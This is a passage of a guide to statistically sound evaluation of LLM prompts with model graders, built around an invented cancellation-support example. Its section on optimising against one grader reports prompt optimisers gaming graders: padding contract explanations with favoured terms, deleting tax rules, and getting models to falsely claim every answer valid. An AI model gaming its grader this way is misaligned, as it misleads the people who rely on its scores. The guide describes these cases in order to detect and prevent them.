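Having several people label each reply also helps. *CheckerBench* used three reviewers and took the majority label on the 57 of 600 items where they disagreed. As with repeated grades, a majority vote removes most mistakes that only one reviewer makes. To save effort, the cancellation team could have two people label every reply and ask someone who knows the policy to settle disagreements. That person should also check replies where both reviewers disagree with the grader, and a few where both reviewers and the grader agree, since a mistake they share would otherwise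 be missed.

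## Comparing prompt versions and choosing the best

Suppose the cancellation team's old prompt passes 40 of the 50 cases and a new version passes 45. Chance or grading errors could produce that difference even if the two prompts are equally good.

### Running both prompts on the same cases

If the team tests each version on a different set of 50 customers, the new one may do better only because its customers asked easier questions. Wang compares this to judging two students by exams from different years. Running both versions on the same cases removes that source of luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the added precision "free", but notes that it depends on roughly the same questions being hard for both systems.

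The team can then ignore every case on which both versions got the same verdict, because those cases don't show which version is better. Here is one way the 50 cases could divide:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 38 | 2 |
| Old version fails | 7 | 3 |

The versions differ on nine cases, and the new one passes seven of them. If the two were equally good, each of the nine would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses can fall in 512 ways, and 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 of those give the old version two passes or fewer. The chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is therefore 2 × 46 ÷ 512, or about 18%. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers usually want a probability below 5%, so the five extra passes are weak evidence that the new version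 is better.

The same totals of 40 and 45 can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many cases differ:

| Cases only the new version passes | Cases only the old version passes | Chance of a result this lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 7 | 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 5 | 30% |

Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Without pairing, two models that each get about half the answers right must differ by 11 percentage points before the gap is unlikely to be chance. Pairing the questions reduces that to 8 points, and averaging several answers per question as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeated trials help more here than they do with a single pass rate, because pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty and what remains is mostly random variation between replies.

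The grader also has to stay the same for both versions. In the Microsoft blog post *Evaluating AI Agents*, jamesasher (2026) compares changing the grader's instructions during a test to moving the goalposts.

### Whether the grader's errors cancel

Developers sometimes argue that a grader's errors don't matter in a comparison because they affect both prompts equally. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, then on average

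observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier is Youden's J. It is 0.75 for the invented example grader, so the better prompt still scores higher, but a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.5.

The errors no longer cancel if the new prompt changes how often the grader is wrong. Suppose both versions have a true pass rate of 80%, but the new one writes longer replies and the grader misses more of their faults. Its specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 on those replies:

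- Old version: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80
- New version: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.84

The four-point gain comes entirely from grading errors. These errors could even hide a decline, since a new version with a true rate of only 76% would have an observed rate of 81.8%. Adding cases makes the false gain more convincing, because with enough of them it will pass any test of statistical significance.

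To separate length from quality, jamesasher suggests a regression, which estimates the effects of version and length at the same time:

score = a + b × version + c × length + error

Here b is the difference between versions for replies of equal length. This works only if the two versions' reply lengths overlap. If nearly every new reply is longer than every old one, the regression can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of length, and the team needs human labels for replies from both versions.

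### When a correction points the wrong way

In the MMLU-Pro test from the previous section, Fiedler also checked how well several corrections handle unequal errors when comparing the two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right one. The questions have an answer key, so Fiedler could calculate the true difference in accuracy and compare it with four estimates:

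- **Raw difference:** one observed pass rate minus the other.
- **Shared correction:** the Rogan–Gladen formula, with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers.
- **Separate corrections:** the same formula, with error rates measured for each model.
- **PPI++:** the version of prediction-powered inference described earlier, with labels from both models' answers.

The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader. The ranges are 95% intervals.

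| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw difference | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate, but the raw verdicts clearly favoured Qwen, mainly because the grader wrongly failed about 25% of Gemma's good answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake larger, because the formula then divides the raw difference by J. With the J of 0.38 measured on Qwen's answers, the difference went from −12.7 to about −33.

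Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated each model's accuracy by about 39 points, yet its raw difference of +2.5 was very close to the true difference of +2.6. When Gemma 4 31B graded the same answers, the raw difference was −4.0.

Fiedler proposes treating a low J for either model and a clear difference in J between them as warning signs. Both were present in biology. But a comparison can mislead even without a clear difference in J. In mathematics, where there was no clear difference, the raw difference and the shared correction still showed a gap that hardly existed.

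Comparing only J can also hide opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, while its sensitivity was about 6 points higher. These differences partly offset each other in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet Gemma led by 9.3 points in the raw comparison, when its true lead was 1.2. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

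None of the methods fully corrected the biology comparison. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval did not contain the true difference. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever estimate looks best. Two versions of one support prompt will probably differ less than two models do, but a version that changes the length or style of the replies could cause the same problem.

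### The best of 20 equally good prompts

Suppose the team tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 have a true pass rate of 80%, the example grader also passes 80% of their answers on average, or 40 out of 50. Any one version has a 5% chance of reaching 45 passes. If the scores vary independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 does, and the best score averages about 90%. On 50 new cases, the winner would average 80%.

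Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that it affects anyone who uses the same labelled data to choose a prompt and to report its performance. More cases reduce the problem. With 200 cases, the best of the 20 would average about 85%.

In practice the 20 scores aren't independent, because the versions share the same cases and much of the same wording. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, show how to allow for this. They compared an original prompt for detecting toxic comments with 36 alternatives, scoring each by its accuracy on whichever group of comments it handled worst. The best alternative scored 1.9 points higher than the original. They then drew 4,000 random samples from the test comments, using the same samples for every prompt, and subtracted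 each prompt's measured gain from its gain in each sample, so that no prompt had a real advantage. The largest remaining gain in each sample averaged 2.7 points, so chance alone could explain the 1.9-point gain. On another task, recognising contradictions between sentences, the best prompt's gain was larger than the average calculated this way.

Ranking all 20 prompts is harder still, because they form 190 pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, nine or ten pairs could look different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) concludes that a ranking has to account for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

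Programs that write prompts automatically repeat this selection many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the program scored versions on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions the program had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

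Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used optimiser in which one language model reads a prompt's failures and proposes a rewrite. These are the average gains with 16 selection questions:

| Task | Gain GEPA measured | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
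| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 selection questions, the two gains differed by no more than 3 points. But GEPA's prompts were no better, partly because scoring each one on more questions left less of the budget for trying new prompts.

A team might respond by accepting an edit only if it passes McNemar's test at the 5% level. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, that rule reduced the real improvement by 7 to 12 points because it rejected good edits that the small test set couldn't confirm. Keeping the best-scoring version during a search is reasonable, as long as nobody treats its score as an estimate of its quality.

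### Optimising against one grader

All three of those tasks have fixed correct answers. When a language model grades the replies, the observed pass rate can rise because the replies improve or because the grader passes more bad ones, and an optimiser keeps the higher-scoring prompt in either case.

Suppose a rewrite of the cancellation prompt leaves its true pass rate at 80% but makes its bad replies so persuasive that the grader's specificity falls to 0.30. The observed pass rate rises to 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 90%. Testing new cases with the same grader would not reveal the error, because the grader would make the same mistakes.

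*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a real example from software that reviews contracts. The software flagged faulty clauses and explained why, and a language model graded the explanations by comparing them with those of human reviewers. A prompt optimiser then rewrote the prompt so that the software surrounded every explanation with stock text full of terms the grader favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the software's precision in flagging faulty clauses did not improve. The test sets were small and the pass rates came from single runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

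In another case, an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labelled compliant because of a data error. The contract software correctly reported the omission, but the grader marked its answer wrong. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the prompt.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. In one task, a model had to build a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, then list possible faults in its answer. The grader read the whole reply, so admitting a fault could lower the score. The prompt optimiser, GEPA, found prompts that led the model to claim that every link was valid. The grader's scores rose, while a separate measure of quality fell. The researchers had told the optimiser to look for loopholes in these runs, so the result doesn't show how often it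 would find them without that instruction.

The winning prompts usually described the trick in plain language. When another model deleted those instructions, the grader's scores fell and the measure of true quality rose. Reading the winning prompt is therefore a quick check. For the cancellation team, a line such as "assure the customer that every step is official policy" would be a warning sign. This check can miss problems, because Biddulph and Carroll found a few prompts that caused the behaviour indirectly. Wahi also points out in a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), that a small, readable edit can have effects that are hard to predict.

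Much of the gain from optimisation can still be real. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on a system that writes research reports with citations, and language models helped to grade the reports. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used for selection. On 500 tasks about new topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, less than half the gain. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised answers, but these did not raise the score even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to choosing from a small sample with a noisy grader. The gain persisted when a model from another family did the grading.

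*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern on Swiss law exams. The researchers optimised prompts for four models with one grader, then tested them with another. Prompts optimised with the strict grader, DeepSeek-V3, gained less under the lenient one, Qwen3 32B, for all four models. The largest relative drop was from 2.8 points to 1.0. Prompts optimised with the lenient grader gained less under the strict one for two models and more for the other two. Since the researchers didn't have people mark these answers, some of the gains seen under both graders could come from errors the graders share.

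### Checking the winner

The usual remedy is to test the winner on fresh cases and have something other than the original grader check it:

1. Before the search starts, the team sets some cases aside and shows them to neither the optimiser nor the people writing prompts.
2. It searches on the remaining cases and picks one winner.
3. It runs the old prompt and the winner once on the fresh cases and compares them in pairs.
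4. People label replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. A grader from another model family can check the rest.

The fresh run needs far fewer replies than the search. Trying 20 versions on 50 cases takes 1,000 replies, and running two versions on 64 fresh cases adds 128. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a check of that size removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still too large to confirm a small improvement. If the cancellation team's two versions differ on about 20% of cases, 64 fresh cases give a margin of error of about ±11 points, and reducing it to ±5 points takes about 300 cases.

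Human labels cost more. Labelling both versions' replies to 100 fresh cases takes 200 labels. If the results again differ in 20% of cases, the margin is about ±9 points. That would be enough to show that a jump like the one in Wahi's contract software was false, but not to tell whether a three-point difference was real.

Very small sets of fresh cases provide little evidence of whether an improvement carries over to new cases. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and 10.5 points on the 19 set aside. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be a coincidence, but a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases means only two more passes. Like the held-out labels used to check a rubric, fresh cases also lose their value if the team keeps reusing them, for example to try the second-best version after the winner fails.

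The result also applies only to the model the team tested. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that clearly improved Gemma 3 12B's results on the group of examples the original prompt had handled worst. None of the gains held on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3 235B, and one of the prompts did significantly worse than the original on both.

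## What people still check by hand

Suppose the cancellation prompt scores 43 out of 50, two passes short of the threshold. Before changing the prompt, someone on the team reads the seven failed replies and finds the following (an invented example):

- Three replies have real faults, such as a made-up refund period.
- Two are good replies that the grader failed for writing "your account settings page" instead of "Account Settings".
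- One correctly tells a customer how to change a credit card, but a colleague had pasted the grading note for a cancellation into that case.
- One uses the new name of a menu on the company's redesigned website. The team had updated the prompt but not the rubric.

The prompt caused only three of the seven failures. With the other four corrected, the score would be 47 and the prompt would pass.

The reader then looks through the replies that passed. One answers a customer who had found the company's charge on a bank statement but had never opened an account. It gives all four cancellation steps and invents nothing, so it meets the rubric. But this customer has no account to cancel and may be a victim of fraud. The rubric doesn't cover this case because nobody on the team had thought of it.

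### Two benchmarks that marked correct work as wrong

Experienced teams make these mistakes too. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published scientific paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after people fixed faults in the grading and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and manages its steps.

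Sayash Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. So about two thirds of the gain came from the scaffold.

The faulty grader was ordinary code, so replacing a language-model grader with code doesn't remove the need to read the failures. The benchmark's makers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs, to allow for rounding and noise. On some tasks all three runs gave exactly the same number, which left no room for rounding. Anthropic's example is an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader required 96.124991…. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and one needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

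On the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the score is 77.78% before the manual check and 95.5% after it. That is 35 of 45 tasks before the check and, without the impossible task, 42 of 44 after it. Of the ten apparent failures, seven were correct answers, two were real failures and one was the impossible task. (Kapoor counts eight regraded tasks, so one of them had probably passed already.) The leaderboard shows a manually checked score only for this entry, so it would be unfair to compare its 95.5% with the other models' automatic scores.

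When researchers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and the grading faults were hard to see among so many real failures. As a prompt improves, good replies that the grader wrongly fails make up a larger share of all the failures it reports. With the example grader (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80), that share is about 6% when the true pass rate is 50%, 36% when it is 90%, and 54% when it is 95%.

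Anthropic's other case comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only results above that score. A model that followed the instructions and stopped at the target therefore failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going could pass.

Faulty tasks can be common. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the same benchmark, removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring contained an error.

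A few broken cases do the most damage when the required pass rate is high. METR (2026) points out that if faulty tasks cap every model's score at 98%, the benchmark can't show whether any model is 99% reliable. Suppose three of the cancellation team's 50 cases are broken and every reply to them fails. The prompt must then pass 45 of the other 47. If the grader passes 90% of replies to the sound cases, the chance of release drops from 62% to 14%.

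Anthropic recommends writing a known good answer for each test case and confirming that the grader passes it. If a model fails every one of many trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the test case before the model. Both checks take little effort, but neither settles what counts as a good answer. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Anthropic considers the model's answer better, but an airline might disagree.

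### People change their criteria as they read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people revise their idea of a good output while they are grading. The researchers named this "criteria drift". They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a prompt test and writes several possible graders for each one, either as code or as instructions for a language model. The user marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the graders that best match those marks.

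Nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud as they worked. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had failed an output only to stay consistent with their earlier marks.

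Participants also interpreted the same rule differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted it there without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which only checked for the symbol, so its results matched the second person's marks but not the first's. More marks from the first person wouldn't have helped, because every grader EvalGen had written for the rule checked only for the symbol.

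The study was small, and participants had little time to revise their criteria more than once. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because people adapted them to the outputs they saw, and a new prompt or model produces new outputs. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

Some of these changes improve a rubric, and others lower its standard. Adding a rule about possible fraud is clearly an improvement. Relaxing "all" to "most" might be one too, or the reader might have got used to a common fault. A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that experts and lay users added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, especially criteria about formatting and readability. But some of their earlier concerns became less prominent, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. The study doesn't establish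 how much of the change was real discovery and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs.

The cancellation team can check a revised rubric on replies that nobody has read yet, and ask someone responsible for the policy to approve any rule the revision relaxes. The team also has to relabel its calibration set, because the existing labels follow the old rules.

Researchers have tried to automate some of this work. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for criteria in the differences between several attempts at the same task, without using a user's grades. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model split rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and clarified the ones a panel of graders disagreed on most. The graders then agreed more with each other, but not more with people.

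### Which replies to read

A reviewer with limited time should start where mistakes are most likely:

1. Read the failures, or a sample if there are too many.
2. Read the borderline replies, which have a score near the case threshold or a split vote over repeated grades.
3. Read the replies on which two graders disagree.
4. Read a random sample of the remaining passes.

*Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) also suggests looking at unusually long replies and conversations that led to complaints, and sampling from each type of request. The reviewer writes down the first thing that went wrong in each output, then groups the notes by type of fault and counts how many fall into each type. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 outputs and continuing until no new types of fault appear. The counts show which faults are common enough to justify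 a separate grader.

The random sample of passes is easy to skip because most of it will be fine. Here is what happens without it. Suppose the prompt produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are good, and the example grader judges them all:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 855 | 45 |
| Bad replies | 20 | 80 |

The observed pass rate is 87.5%. A reviewer who reads all 125 failures finds the 45 good replies among them and changes them to passes, which raises the rate to 92%. The correction turns an underestimate of the true rate, 90%, into an overestimate, because the 20 bad replies still count as passes.

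Kapoor mentions another benchmark, TauBench, that counted empty replies as successes, an error nobody would find by reading only the failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did substantially worse on software tasks when METR judged the work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring. People who read only borderline replies and those on which graders disagree also miss mistakes that every grader makes with confidence, such as accepting "enter your password again" as a normal step.

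If a share e of the passed replies are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen passes include no bad ones is

chance of a clean sample = (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of the replies a model passed were actually bad, the chance of checking 60 of them and finding no mistakes would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Finding none in 60 is therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than about 5% of the passes are bad, but the rate could still be 3% or 4%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

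| Random passes read, all correct | Highest error rate that still fits (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In the example with 1,000 replies, 20 of the 875 that passed are bad (2.3%), and a sample of 60 passes would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. A single run of the 50 cases yields only about 44 passes, so the team needs replies to other customer messages to reach 60. If it ran the same 50 messages again instead, it would learn less about the replies other customers will get.

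### Finding doubtful scores with prediction sets

A statistical method might help to choose which scores a person should check. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, replace the grader's single score with a set of plausible ones:

1. People and the grader score the same outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers record the gap between the two scores for each output.
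2. They sort the gaps and choose one large enough to cover about 90% of them. With 120 outputs, it is the 109th smallest.
3. For a new output, the prediction set contains every score within that gap of the grader's score.

If the chosen gap is 1, a grader's score of 3 becomes the set 2, 3, 4, and a score of 5 becomes 4, 5. As long as the new outputs resemble the old ones, on average at least 90% of the sets will contain the human score. Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting the grader's score when the set has one or two values, and considering a human check when it has all five values.

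They tested this with four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The sets had about 3.0 values on average for relevance and 3.9 for coherence, but 4.9 for both fluency and consistency with the source. Under their rule, people would have to check almost every score for fluency and consistency, the two criteria these models can't grade reliably.

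The method was much less successful at finding individual doubtful scores. Across all 1,918 observations, the correlation between the size of the set and the grader's error was 0.576. Within a single criterion, it was only 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Most of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between the criteria.

The formula explains much of this. For a given grader and criterion, every output gets the same gap, so the size of the set depends only on how close the grader's score is to the end of the scale. Every summary with a 3 gets an equally large set, however easy it was to judge. Gupta and Kumar found that different graders tended to give large sets to the same summaries, which they took as a sign that those summaries were hard to judge. But similar scores from the graders would produce the same pattern. Gupta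 and Kumar acknowledge that a learned measure of error might work better than the fixed one they used.

The basic method can't identify doubtful replies from pass/fail verdicts alone. Suppose the cancellation team has 100 labels and the grader agrees with 92 of them. With a coverage target of 90%, every set contains only the grader's verdict, while with a target of 95%, every set contains both "pass" and "fail". The team needs a finer signal, such as how many of ten repeated grades were passes.

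Gupta and Kumar also looked for contradictions in side-by-side comparisons, where a grader prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible groups of three were contradictory, depending on the grader, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one contradictory group. For one document, Mistral Small's preferences were contradictory in 17 of 56 groups. A team that compares several prompt versions could have people read those cases first.

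### What reviewers miss

Human review is slow. METR runs about 1,000 trials to evaluate one model, which in theory takes a day. Language models, keyword searches and people then flag trials in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers check them. With repairs and restarts, the process takes at least one to two weeks.

Reviewers also get tired. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled batches of texts by sentiment. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement between the labellers also fell most steeply. A change in the mix of texts could also lengthen the runs, but the longer runs and falling agreement together suggest that people had begun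 to label without much thought.

Fatigue affects some people more than others. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who labelled pictures with an average accuracy of 94.9%. The accuracy of 18 of them fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, though some of the 18 may have stopped trying.

People don't always give the same passage the same label twice. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. When they were shown 80 passages again without warning, one person gave the same label 61 times and the other 67. Labels for annoyance are unusually subjective, so reviewers checking a reply against four permitted facts should be more consistent. The cancellation team can measure this by including a few unannounced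 repeats in each review.

People can also share a model grader's weaknesses. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language-model answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Both the grader and the reviewer could miss an invented step in a long, confident reply.

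A reviewer who sees the grader's verdict first may simply accept it. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rely too much on AI systems. They also cite a paper that claimed GPT-4 could ace MIT's computer science and engineering exams. Within hours, other researchers showed that the claim was unsound, partly because it relied on GPT-4 grading its own answers.

A reviewer who reads only replies the grader failed can infer the verdict even when it is hidden. To avoid this, the team can mix passes and failures, have the reviewer decide on each reply, and only then show the grader's verdict and reasons. The reasons are still worth reading because the grader may have caught something the reviewer missed, such as an invented phone number. If the team records both the first and the final decision, it can see how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the grader's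 verdict and reasons.

### When the examiners disagree and the models don't

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model graders on essays for a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. All the graders had the same question, reference answer and official grading rules, and none saw another's scores.

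The three models that the researchers studied most closely agreed with each other much more than the examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.77 for Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, and only 0.36 for the examiners. It would be easy to conclude that the models were the better graders, but almost all of the gap came from three answers to one question:

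| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

Each of these answers reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the case. The grading rules allow 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while B and C treated it as a smaller flaw. On the other 12 answers, alpha was almost the same for the examiners (0.73) and the models (0.79).

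The models' agreement doesn't establish who was right, because they found nothing the examiners had missed. All three models mentioned the missing section in their reasons. The dispute was over how many points to deduct for the omission, which the people who write the rules must decide. If the Thai Bar Council decided that the citation was essential, nearly all the models would be wrong. By the researchers' count, 22 of the 26 leaned towards B and C, three were in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, on two of the three answers.

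Averaging the examiners' scores wouldn't settle the dispute either. The average for the first answer is 5.3, which no examiner considered right. A team that chose the grader closest to the average would also tend to get one that followed the majority, and might never learn of another reasonable view.

The sample is very small, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. A practice session to agree on difficult points might have prevented much of the split, but the researchers deliberately left it out because real bar examiners don't have one either. Still, this type of dispute is common. Two reviewers of a cancellation reply might disagree, for example, about whether "follow the prompts on the screen" counts as the confirmation step, and the team has to settle such cases in the rubric.

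### How often to review

Anthropic's guide says occasional human review is enough once the grading system is robust. It also recommends reading a sample of transcripts (the full records of runs) every week, and not taking a score at face value until someone has read some of them. These recommendations are compatible if the occasional review is formal labelling and the weekly reading is a quick check for surprises.

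Husain and Shankar recommend that an expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. For a live system, they suggest reading at least 100 new outputs in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones each week between reviews. A stable system may need only a monthly review. They present these numbers as opinions from practice, which a team can use as a starting point.

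A team that has already measured its grader's errors still has good reason to read some replies before each release. A new prompt or model can introduce faults that nobody has labelled, a new version of the grader can be more or less strict, and customers may start asking about something else. Most releases involve at least one of these changes. The best argument for reviewing only occasionally is that reading more of the same kind of reply adds little and tires the reviewers, but that applies only while the replies stay similar.

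A short review will usually catch a common new fault but probably miss a rare one. If a reviewer reads 30 random passes and a new fault affects 10% of all passes, the chance of seeing it at least once is 96%. At 5% the chance is 79%, and at 1% it is only 26%. For a fault that is rare but expensive, such as a promise of a large refund, the team needs test cases written to provoke it and a code check where possible. If a bad reply could do serious harm, a person should approve every reply before it goes out.

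With 50 cases, the cancellation team can read every reply before each release, which by Husain and Shankar's estimate takes about half an hour. The grader is most useful between releases, when the team may try a dozen edits in a day and produce 600 replies, more than anyone could read. A team with 5,000 cases would have to follow the sampling procedure instead. After the release, the cancellation team should read some real conversations each week, and could move to monthly reviews once several weekly reviews in a row have turned up nothing new. It would have reason to return to weekly reviews if the model changes, the website is redesigned or complaints rise.
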